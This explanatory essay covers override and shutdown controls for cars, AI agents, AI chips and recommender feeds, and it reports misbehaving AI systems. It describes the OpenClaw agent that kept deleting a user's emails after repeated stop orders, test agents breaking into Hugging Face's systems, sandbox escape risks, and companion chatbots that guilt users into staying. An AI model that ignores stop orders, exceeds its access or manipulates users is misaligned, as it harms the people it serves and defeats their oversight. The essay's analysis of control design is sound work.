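The US Congress has ordered a stricter control for cars, but no carmaker has to install it yet. A 2021 law requires a safety standard that would make new passenger cars detect an impaired driver and "prevent or limit" the car's operation. According to *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, a car could meet the law's definition by monitoring how the person drives, measuring blood alcohol, or both. Detection must be passive, so the driver doesn't have to blow into a tube. Many US states already require people convicted of drunk driving to do that, using a device called an ignition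 interlock.

The car itself would make the decision under the law, which critics call a "kill switch" mandate. The definition doesn't include a switch that police or a carmaker could operate remotely, or an override for the driver. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), an earlier notice inviting public comment, covers alcohol, drowsiness and distraction but leaves out drugs because the technology to detect them is immature and has no test methods.

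The law set a deadline of November 2024 for the final rule, with a possible extension of up to three years. NHTSA missed the deadline, and its February 2026 report gives no date for the rule. In January 2026, the House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block the mandate's funding, according to The Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired*. A separate bill to repeal the mandate was still in committee when CBT News' *Controversial kill switch mandate lives on* appeared later that year.

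Cars that stop drunk people from driving could save many lives. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or higher. The obstacle is accuracy, because NHTSA knows of no technology that comes close to being right 99.9% of the time, and even that would not be enough.

Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year. If a drunk-driving detector wrongly flagged one sober trip in a thousand, it would block or limit about 227 million of them. NHTSA estimates fewer errors, in the millions to tens of millions, but doesn't show its calculation. The agency also cites an estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. Even if the detector caught 99.9% of those, nearly two-thirds of the trips it flagged would have sober drivers.

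The right response depends on when the car detects the problem. Before the trip begins, the car can stay parked, which is usually safe. Once it is moving, NHTSA warns that stopping in the lane could cause the kind of crash the law is meant to prevent. Staying parked can also be dangerous if the car wrongly blocks a sober driver, who may be trying to escape a wildfire or take a child to hospital.

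### When should the machine win?

Suppose a machine and a person disagree, and the machine is right with probability *p*. Let *A* be the harm if the machine yields when it is right, and *B* the harm if it overrules the person when it is wrong. Letting the machine overrule the person causes less harm on average when *pA* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. If the two harms are equal, the machine only has to be right more than half the time. If wrongly overruling the person is ten times as harmful as wrongly yielding, the machine has to be right in more than ten cases out of eleven.

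A machine that can overrule its user should be judged by how often it is right when the two disagree, which can be far less often than its overall accuracy suggests. An aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor may work correctly on almost every flight. But when it signals a stall while a competent pilot sees normal speed and a level nose, a broken sensor is a likely explanation. The drunk-driving detector has the same weakness because sober trips are far more common than drunk ones.

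Auto GCAS does well by this measure. It waits until *p* is close to one, and *A* is the loss of a pilot and an aircraft. A mistaken pull-up usually just delays the pilot by a few seconds and interrupts a manoeuvre, though *B* could be much larger if another aircraft were flying just above. The original MCAS did badly because it was wrong every time on the flights with a faulty sensor, and it could keep pushing the nose down until the aircraft crashed.

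The case for overruling a user is strongest when the person is unconscious or has too little time to react, because there is no judgement to overrule. A person who actively resists is at least awake, which is a reason for the machine to yield. That reason is weaker when the person's judgement is impaired. A disoriented pilot may be certain that he is flying level while he dives, and a drunk driver may be certain that he can drive. A machine that yields to anyone who insists would not stop the drunk driver.

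The formula also leaves out who bears the harm. A householder who accepts a higher bill for a cooler room mostly affects only herself, at least until the grid is close to failing. A drunk driver endangers people who never agreed to the risk, which justifies a firmer control if the detector is accurate enough. Until detectors are that accurate, the word "limit" in the US law may be more useful than "prevent". If the detector indicated alcohol, the car could allow a second test or let the driver travel slowly for a short distance. The sober driver in front of the wildfire could then get away, and a drunk driver would do less damage at 20 miles an hour than at 70.

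## How do you stop an AI agent that acts through other systems?

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps by using other software, such as an email account, a calendar or a bank's payment service. A language model chooses each step, and an ordinary program sends the choice to those services. Unlike a driver who overrides automatic braking and feels at once whether it worked, someone who stops an agent often can't tell, because the model may have stopped while a bank's computer is still carrying out instructions it received a minute earlier.

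### Typing "stop"

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted hundreds of Summer Yue's emails, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). Yue directs work at Meta on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The agent, an open-source program called OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini and took her orders as chat messages from her phone.

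She had asked it to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she explained that this had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. In compaction, the software condenses the older parts of a conversation to make room in the model's limited working memory, and the condensed version left out her instruction.

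Willison also describes her screenshot of what followed, in which she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands that put her mail in the trash. She then ran to the computer and ended the processes by hand. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers later told her that the single word "stop" would have worked.

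They were pointing to a part of OpenClaw that sorts messages before the model receives them. OpenClaw's *FAQ* lists phrases that abort a run if the user sends them as the whole message. By default, any other message the user sends during a run goes to the model at its next step, as guidance. Within days of the incident, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list. The list now includes all three of Yue's orders, but not "stop deleting my email."

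The model has to interpret a stop request made in conversation, as it does any other text. The request may arrive late, and the model may misread it or give it less weight than the task. A control outside the model ends the process regardless of what the model would do next. Factory engineers keep the stop circuit separate from the machine's ordinary controller for the same reason. OpenClaw has both kinds of control. Its connecting program, the gateway, handles typed commands itself, according to OpenClaw's *Slash commands*. But the FAQ tells users to ask the agent to end a process it has left running in the background.

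Fortune (2026) reported that Yue called her error a "rookie mistake". That seems too hard on her, since most people would expect "STOP OPENCLAW" to stop the agent. The agent later told her it would record her request as a permanent rule in a file that survives compaction. This makes the rule harder to lose, but it still works only if the model follows it. If she had given the agent permission to read mail but not delete it, her condition would have held even after the model lost it.

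### One payment agent, forty invoices

Suppose a firm's agent is paying 40 invoices when a clerk notices that it has been paying dollar invoices in pounds, without converting the amounts. She presses "stop". By then the bank has paid 15 invoices, and a request to pay one more is on its way. The bank has accepted another eight for its afternoon payment run. The agent has handed ten to a second copy of itself to save time, and neither copy has started on the last six.

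If the button only ends the main agent's process, it saves those six.

If a firm shuts down an AI agent just after it has sent a request to pay a supplier the wrong amount, the request may still reach the bank, which then pays and sends a confirmation to a program that is no longer running. The firm's records may show only that the agent tried to pay. If a clerk assumes that the payment failed and sends the right amount by hand, the supplier receives both payments.

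An essay on the engineering blog tianpan.co proposes splitting an action such as a payment into two steps. The payment tool first prepares the payment, then checks that the agent still has permission before committing it. The stop button withdraws that permission, so a prepared payment lapses. Programmers have to build this into every tool the agent uses, and the check can't stop a payment the bank has already committed.

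The eight payments in the bank's queue no longer depend on the agent, so somebody has to cancel them at the bank before the afternoon run. Somebody also has to stop the second copy, which is still making the same currency mistake. OpenClaw's helpers, for example, run in their own sessions. OpenClaw's *Agent coordination* gives a separate command for ending one or all of them, but a user who doesn't know the helpers exist won't think to use it.

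That leaves the 15 invoices already paid. The tianpan.co essay sorts actions by what can undo them:

- A reversible action has a clean inverse, as when someone cancels a scheduled payment or deletes a draft.
- A compensable action has no inverse, but another action can make up for it. An honest supplier can refund the excess or deduct it from the next bill.
- Nothing the system does can undo an irreversible action. If one of the 15 invoices was a fraud and the recipient has emptied the account, the money has probably gone.

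The essay recommends that the engineer who connects a tool classify its actions as reversible or irreversible in advance, because the model cannot determine whether an email can be unsent. An agent should then wait for a person's approval before it does anything irreversible. In the example, this would delay payments to new suppliers more than payments to old ones, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

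### Where a stop can act

The clerk or the firm's technical staff can intervene at several points between the model and the bank. The times below are typical but vary by system.

| What to do | Speed | Reach | Side effects and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the agent's process | About a second, once someone reaches the right machine | One running agent | Leaves sent requests, queued jobs and other copies alone; may leave a task half done |
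| Cancel queued actions | Seconds to minutes for each service | Work that has not begun | Requires a list of every queue; may cancel sound work too |
| Revoke credentials, the keys and passwords the agent uses | Immediate if the service checks each time; otherwise when they expire | Every copy that uses them, on any machine | Accepted instructions still go ahead; locks out anyone who shares the credentials |
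| Cut network links | Seconds | Everything that uses the connection | Local programs keep running; staff may lose their view of the agent and their means of repair |
| Withdraw computing power | Seconds for a rented machine, possibly days for a licensed chip | Everything on that hardware | Stops unrelated work and may erase evidence held in memory |

The order of the shutdown steps matters. If the technical staff cut the office network first, the clerk may be unable to reach the bank to cancel the eight queued payments. They should probably first revoke the agent's credentials, then stop both copies, and then cancel the payments from a human employee's account. If the agent were attacking other computers, it would be better to cut the network at once, even if that makes the cleanup harder.

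An agent's program and its model often run in different places, such as an office computer and a data centre, so the connection between them is a useful place to cut. Without the model, the agent can't choose another step, but it may already have started a script that needs no further choices. One command in Yue's screenshot included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old", and a loop like that can finish without the model.

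On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that run agents, with formal guidance to follow. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting its network access and communication with the model's infrastructure. It also wants them to name the people responsible for each agent and monitor agents as they work. For riskier uses, the NCSC recommends a sandbox, a closed environment from which the agent can reach only what its task requires. It warns that an agent may find weaknesses in the sandbox, so organisations need several barriers.

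Much of this advice concerns what an organisation does before anything goes wrong. The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that staff can cut off the agent without locking out the employee who started it. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly. If a bank doesn't check whether a firm has revoked a credential, an agent that pays one invoice every ten seconds can keep paying until the credential expires. It can make 90 more payments if the credential has 15 minutes left, but only six if it has one minute left.

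Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that the agency also asks organisations to make it easy for others to see whose agent they are dealing with. An outsider may notice a problem before the agent's owner does. Perez recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were.

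An organisation may not need an agent. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with the NCSC and agencies from three other countries, suggests that firms consider simplifying or eliminating a low-value repetitive process before handing it to an agent.

### How Knight Capital failed to stop

Stockbrokers met these problems years earlier, with simpler and much faster software. Knight Capital, a US broker, used an automatic router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. According to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator (the SEC) on the router's failure, Knight stopped using one function in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter signalled to this function when a customer's order had been filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere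 in the program and didn't retest the function.

In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old function. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and switched on the old function, which kept sending orders without counting what it had bought or sold.

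The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with billions of dollars' worth of shares it didn't want and lost more than $460 million on them.

Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started the old function there as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it malfunctioned and no clear guidance on when to disconnect it. If staff had disconnected it first and diagnosed the fault later, some customers would have missed a morning's trading, a small loss compared with the damage the router did.

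Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent 97 automatic emails that mentioned the router and an error, but nobody had designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them, as the SEC noted when it announced the case. After the opening, staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's $2 million limit, and nothing connected that limit to the router.

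The SEC had already adopted a rule meant to prevent this in 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with direct access to the market to have controls that block orders before they leave the firm if the orders would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, have an obviously wrong price or size, or are duplicates. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. Five months before the failure, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

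Besides limits, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires "kill functionality", which means that a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange where it trades. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is behind each order. Otherwise, it would have to stop everything to stop one faulty program. Compliance staff must have access to the control or be in constant contact with someone who does. Once a year, the firm must test whether its systems and controls can handle twice the heaviest traffic of the previous six months.

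ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's markets regulator, lets a firm use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of a literal button, as long as a single decision can withdraw all orders or any chosen part of them at once. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* also lets an exchange cancel a member's waiting orders if the member can't do so for technical reasons, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates.

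But a kill function cancels only unfilled orders. It wouldn't have returned the shares Knight had already bought, just as it wouldn't recover the 15 payments in the clerk's batch. For fast systems, the automatic limits probably matter more. According to an opinion article in Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is to pause the activity unless staff establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Stopping by default is sensible, but at Knight's speed, 30 minutes would have let through more than 2 million trades.

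Office agents are harder to stop than trading programs in one respect. A trading firm deals with a known set of exchanges, where cancelling an order is routine. An office agent may use a bank, an email account and a supplier's website. The way to cancel an action differs between them, and sometimes there is none.

### After the stop

The first job after a stop is to preserve the evidence. Switching off the machine may erase the only record of what the agent was doing. The agent's own account is a poor substitute, because compaction can remove past actions from the model's context, as it removed Yue's instruction, and the model can treat a failed request as successful. The tianpan.co essay therefore recommends keeping a ledger outside the agent, with one row for each action. The program records each intended action before taking it, then adds the service's reply.

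With a ledger, the clerk would see 16 attempted payments and 15 confirmations. She could give the bank the reference number of the unconfirmed payment and ask what happened to it. Without a ledger, she would have to piece together the morning's payments from bank statements and emails.

Repairs come next, and deadlines may decide their order. The eight queued payments will go out that afternoon, so the clerk should cancel them before she asks any supplier for a refund. A repair can also fail, for example because a supplier's account has closed. The system then has to retry it or hand it to a person. Its screen should show which repairs are still outstanding, because a clerk who sees only "stopped" may assume there is nothing left to do.

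Restarting needs a separate decision, as it does on a factory machine. An agent that comes back with its old task list might pay all 40 invoices again. Before the restart, somebody has to correct the currency error, compare the list with the ledger and check that no old job is waiting to run. The Gulf News article recommends agreeing beforehand who may approve a restart, since technical staff know how to disconnect a system but business staff know what the interruption affects.

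Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found none that fully explains what to preserve after a stop or when operation may resume.

Firms can at least rehearse stopping an agent. The tianpan.co essay advises engineers to press "stop" at every stage of a test run: between two steps, in the middle of a request, after an action has succeeded but before the agent has received confirmation, and during repairs after an earlier stop. The stop can fail in a different way at each of these points. Pressing it after the agent has finished doesn't show whether it can interrupt the agent's work.

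### Off-switches in chips

All these controls work only if the person who wants to stop an agent controls its machine or accounts, or can persuade someone who does. Some researchers propose building a control into the specialised chips that run large AI models, so that it would still work if the machine's owner refused to cooperate.

An "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission to work. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would each control a simple but necessary operation, such as adding numbers or passing data along.

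Each block creates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an authoriser, perhaps a national regulator. The authoriser returns a digitally signed licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance. Every operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the block stops working. The allowance starts at zero each time the chip powers up.

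Using so many blocks makes the lock hard to break, because a thief would have to disable most of them on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would need 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of such proposals, considers 40,000 a tight limit once the blocks include defences against physical attack. Even at three times that size, they would take up 1.5% of the chip, so space isn't the main obstacle.

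Speed is a bigger limitation, because a chip can keep running until its licence expires. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leaves time to repair a network failure before chips can't renew and legitimate work stops. But a chip with three days left can run for three more days after the authoriser decides to stop it. A shorter licence would make the stop faster but a network failure more disruptive. A robotaxi company faces the same trade-off when it decides what a car should do without a signal.

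The design therefore suits slow dangers better than emergencies. It could make a shipment of stolen chips useless within days, or halt a training run that lasts for months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap, Thorsteinson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system of licences as a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt large-scale AI development. Such licences would not help the clerk, whose agent needs little computing power and has only 40 invoices to pay.

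The lock is also a blunt control, because a chip without a licence stops everything it runs, including a hospital's software as well as a dangerous agent. Petrie suggests that later versions could license particular models. Whoever holds the signing keys gains great power over other people's computers. The lock would be worthless if a thief copied the keys, and the chips would stop permanently if someone destroyed every copy. Petrie proposes keeping backups and requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the keys.

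None of this can happen soon, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the ones already in use, which have no such blocks.

### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting the developer. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, it can shut down its own service, remove the weights from its website and publish a corrected version. But the copies people have already downloaded will still work, and their owners can make more.

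A hidden off-switch in the accompanying software wouldn't solve this, because the person who runs the copy also controls that software and can delete the switch or keep the computer offline. Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026 would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to halt their models, but a law can't give developers a connection to a stranger's computer. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jason Rebholz, who runs a company that tracks agents, compares a universal switch to shutting down the whole internet.

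The only people who can still stop a copy are those who run it or supply its hardware. If a cloud company finds out that a customer's agent is attacking others, it can close the customer's account. Chip licences could in principle stop copies on privately owned hardware, but only on new chips, and everything else running on those chips would stop too. Rebholz advises companies to control their own agents and keep other people's out with the usual defences against intruders. A bank can likewise refuse payment orders from an agent it doesn't recognise, even if no one can switch that agent off.

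## What can users switch off in a recommender system?

A recommender system selects and ranks items such as posts, videos or products for a person, usually by predicting that person's behaviour. Unlike an AI agent that makes payments, it takes no action that someone could cancel. A user can scroll past a recommended video, but the system picks the next one by the same method. The user can change the method only if the company provides a control for doing so, either by choice or because a law requires it.

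### How a feed picks the next post

When someone opens a social media app, the system first selects perhaps a thousand candidate posts from the millions available. Some come from accounts the person follows, others from accounts that similar people liked. A model then predicts how likely this person is to like each post, reply to it or watch it to the end. The system combines these predictions into a score for each post and shows the highest-scoring posts first. It records what the person does next and uses that data for later predictions.

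Suppose a company counts one reply as ten likes when it ranks posts. A user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, so its score is 0.10 + 10 × 0.01, or 0.20. The user has a 5% chance of liking post B and a 4% chance of replying to it, so its score is 0.05 + 10 × 0.04, or 0.45. Post B ranks first, although the user is half as likely to like it. If people reply to B because it annoys them, the ranking favours annoying posts even though nobody intended it to.

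The last step turns the process into a loop. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) quotes a description of the loop as "potentially endless", because people's choices supply the data that train the models, and the models shape what people come to prefer. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026) fitted a simplified model of the loop to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets from 2018 to 2022. In the best-fitting version, what users saw depended mostly on their own history and that of the people most like them. The researchers inferred this, since they could observe retweets but not feeds.

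A woman who watched several weight-loss videos last month and wants no more of them has several options. She can press "not interested", which adds one record that the model weighs against everything she has watched. She can use a topic setting to filter out videos the system recognises as being about weight loss, though it may miss one with "wellness journey" in the title. A reset deletes the records behind the predictions, but she still follows the same accounts, and the system starts recording again with her next click. She can also switch to a feed without profiling, which ranks videos without using her past behaviour, or leave the service.

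The usual feed without profiling is chronological, with the newest posts from followed accounts at the top. It still favors accounts that post often, because one that posts 40 times a day takes up 40 times as much of the feed as one that posts once.

### Do the buttons work?

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, tested the smallest of these controls on YouTube in *Does This Button Work?* (2022). The 22,722 volunteers installed a browser extension with a button for rejecting a recommended video. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of the site's four feedback signals, depending on the volunteer's group. In the comparison group, it sent nothing. Mozilla then measured how often YouTube kept recommending similar videos.

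"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these unwanted recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, and the dislike button prevented 12%. "Not interested", the button whose label best describes what the user wants, prevented 11%, so someone who would have received 100 unwanted videos would still get 89.

YouTube replied that its controls were not meant to filter out whole topics. This is a fair objection to Mozilla's measure, which counted similar videos as well as the rejected one. But users cannot tell how narrowly YouTube interprets their clicks. Mozilla's figures describe YouTube in 2022 and may not hold for its current system. Such controls are likely to remain weak wherever a single click on "not interested" is weighed against thousands of hours of viewing.

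### The duty to offer an alternative

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main criteria their recommenders use. A platform that offers several versions of its feed must let users switch between them at any time, with a control they can easily reach directly from the feed. Article 38 requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling. The law does not require this version to be the default.

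A broader Chinese rule took effect in March 2022. It requires companies that use recommendation algorithms to give users either an option that doesn't target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendation off. If a user turns it off, the company must stop using it at once. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that the system uses to describe them, so the woman in the example could delete a "weight loss" tag and keep the rest of her personalised feed.

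Users can have a legal right to switch off a recommender without having a usable control for doing so. Fabbri examined the audit and risk reports on Instagram, TikTok and YouTube produced under the DSA and concluded that the platforms had avoided interpreting their duties in any substantive way and settled for minimal compliance. He also found that Facebook's page on the main criteria behind its notification recommender had been blank until an update in March 2025. His study covers what the companies reported, so it can't show whether pressing a particular button changes the feed.

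The European Commission, which enforces these rules against the largest platforms, has not explained in detail what makes a control easily accessible, so a Dutch court had to decide first.

### The feed that kept switching back

Facebook and Instagram had chronological feeds in 2025, but users had trouble finding them, and the apps returned to the profiled feed when a user closed and reopened them or moved to another section. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom complained to the Irish regulator in April (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right*). In September it sued Meta, which owns both platforms, in a fast-track procedure. The Dutch parliamentary election was due on 29 October, and the group argued that public debate suffers when people can't be sure which posts they see and why (Reuters, 2026, *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological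 feeds*).

The District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta on 2 October. Although Article 27 doesn't expressly require a user's choice to last, the court reasoned that choosing a feed without profiling takes a deliberate step, and that someone who moves to another part of the app has not decided to undo it. The court found that making users choose repeatedly causes "choice fatigue" and infringes their autonomy, and so also breached Article 25's ban on manipulative interface designs, known as dark patterns.

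An Amsterdam court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice of feed when they move between sections or start a new session. Meta also had to make the control directly accessible on Facebook's home page, on Instagram's home page in the Android app, and in the short-video section of both platforms. According to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*, Meta could not offer a search page as its no-profiling feed. The court refused to make Meta label feeds as "Profiled".

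EU law takes the opposite approach with automatic emergency braking, which must switch back on every time the car starts. The difference makes sense because that reset protects other people on the road. A user who stays on a chronological feed doesn't endanger others in that way, and resetting her choice returns her to the feed that keeps people on the platform longer.

Meta had two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. It argued that the changes would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the election. Fabbri (2026) points out in *Ineffective by design* that such a lapse would have let Meta avoid making the changes at all. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of the year, so Dutch users went into the election without the controls the lawsuit had sought.

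Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. It had said it would need at least roughly twice that long. About 4% of users didn't get the changes until mid-March, a delay Meta attributed to bugs and other technical problems.

On appeal, Meta no longer contested the breach, although it planned to do so in separate full proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days of non-compliance, and the judges thought this too weak an incentive for a company with its finances.

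Bits of Freedom lost on some points. It argued that users would not understand the small "v" beside the "For You" label on Instagram, but the judges considered this a common symbol for a menu. It also complained that some functions disappear when a user chooses the feed without profiling, but the judges set this aside because the group had not attached a claim to it. The ruling therefore leaves open how much worse a platform may make that feed. Even if the platform saves a user's choice, the loss of useful functions could still push them back to the profiled feed.

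Checking whether Meta obeyed the court's orders took months of repeated testing. Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reports that Meta introduced the changes in phases and often showed different versions to different groups of users. When testers saw the old interface, they couldn't tell whether it was a bug, an experiment or a refusal to comply. In August, Bits of Freedom concluded that Meta appeared to be following all the orders. The organization had won the case and had no obvious reason to be lenient, which gives its conclusion some credibility.

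The orders cover only users in the Netherlands. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri expects that Meta may give Dutch users the same feed controls as users in the rest of the EU if it wins.

### What changes when people switch off the algorithm

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found that these users spent much less time on the platforms than those who kept the default feed. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends.

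Over the three-month study, the researchers found no significant change in users' polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes. People who switch off the algorithm to get more reliable news may even see less of it. However, Meta changed its ordinary feed during the study, and users' exposure to trustworthy news rose relative to untrustworthy news at about the same time, so the default feed may have looked better than usual in the comparison.

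A shorter test on X, formerly Twitter, gave a similar result. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) compared a week on the algorithmic timeline with a week on the chronological one. The news in people's feeds changed quickly and substantially, but their attitudes and their impressions of the platform mostly stayed the same.

Feed algorithms may affect what people think more than these results suggest. Both samples would have included many people who had used algorithmic feeds for years. If the algorithm had already influenced them, switching it off might have come too late to reveal that influence.

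In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active X users in the United States, without X's involvement, and 4,965 people completed the study. At the start, 76% used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some people switched feeds and the rest kept the one they had.

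The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and kept it. The differences are in percentage points.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Turned the algorithm on | Turned it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
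| Viewed Ukraine's President Zelensky unfavourably | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Only the differences in the middle column are statistically significant. A small sample can't explain why switching off had no significant effect, because that comparison included about 3,760 people, while the one for switching on included only about 1,200. Switching on had modest effects, about an eighth of a standard deviation on a combined measure of political attitudes. Neither switch changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

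The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. News organisations wrote 27% of the posts on the chronological feed and 11% of those on the algorithmic feed, while political activists wrote 22% and 27% respectively. The algorithm also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones.

### Is the earlier influence undone?

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. Participants who turned the algorithm on were more likely to start following conservative activists. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, so the activists' posts would still appear if the user switched back. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of participants who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never turned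 it on.

As with the payment agent, switching off a recommendation algorithm doesn't undo what it has already done. A user may be glad she found some accounts through recommendations, but to unfollow the others, she first has to remember which ones were recommended. A history reset that listed those accounts would help her more than one that only deleted her viewing records.

The experiment does not fully prove this explanation. Nobody turned the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers did not directly observe whether its influence lasts after switching back. The people who started on the chronological feed had also chosen it. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics didn't remove the difference between them and other users, but a trait such as a desire for control could still contribute to it. The results also cover only one platform in one summer, and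 X can change its algorithm at any time.

Switching off a recommender might have effects that studies of individuals can't detect, because public debate stays much the same when only a few thousand people change feeds. Pisani and colleagues simulated what would happen if everyone in their Italian data moved to a chronological feed. In the simulation, users spread their attention over more politicians and news outlets, and those accounts' audiences overlapped more. Retweeting fell modestly.

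This result is less certain than the experimental ones, partly because users in the model never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before. The model therefore largely leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which seems to be how the algorithm on X had its lasting effect. The researchers also looked for a change to the recommender that would increase both retweeting and diversity, but the one they found delivered only about a tenth of the chronological feed's benefits. If that holds on real platforms, a company that earns money from engagement has little reason to make the chronological feed the default.

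A user might also want to keep a personalised feed but see less of one kind of post. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested this on X with 1,256 people over ten days. One experiment reduced participants' exposure to posts that expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and another increased it. This changed how participants felt about the other party, which neither switch had done in the seven-week study. A control aimed at a particular kind of content may therefore achieve more than turning off the whole algorithm. But the researchers needed a browser extension to reorder the feed, which users can't install in X's phone app.

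### What makes it hard to leave

People who leave a platform stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow as well as those the algorithm recommends. If the followed accounts have much of the influence on users, leaving should have effects that switching feeds does not, and some evidence suggests it does. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarised. In another, during the 2020 election, deactivation seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

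In the 2020 study, the researchers paid people to deactivate their accounts, which gives some idea of how reluctant users are to leave. Someone who leaves Facebook can download her photos, but she loses the neighbourhood group and the family news that her cousin posts only there. Her friends face the same problem, so they may all stay on a platform they would gladly leave together.

In July 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed the risks of addictive design on Facebook and Instagram. According to the Commission, as quoted by Fabbri, features such as highly personalised recommendations feed the urge to keep scrolling and put the brain into "autopilot mode". Users in this state may never consider pressing an exit button, even when it is in front of them.

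Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, can try to keep users talking when they say goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and two colleagues analysed 1,200 replies to users' goodbyes from six popular companion apps. In more than a third of cases, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would miss something interesting. Others made the user feel guilty, ignored the goodbye, or described the character physically holding the user back.

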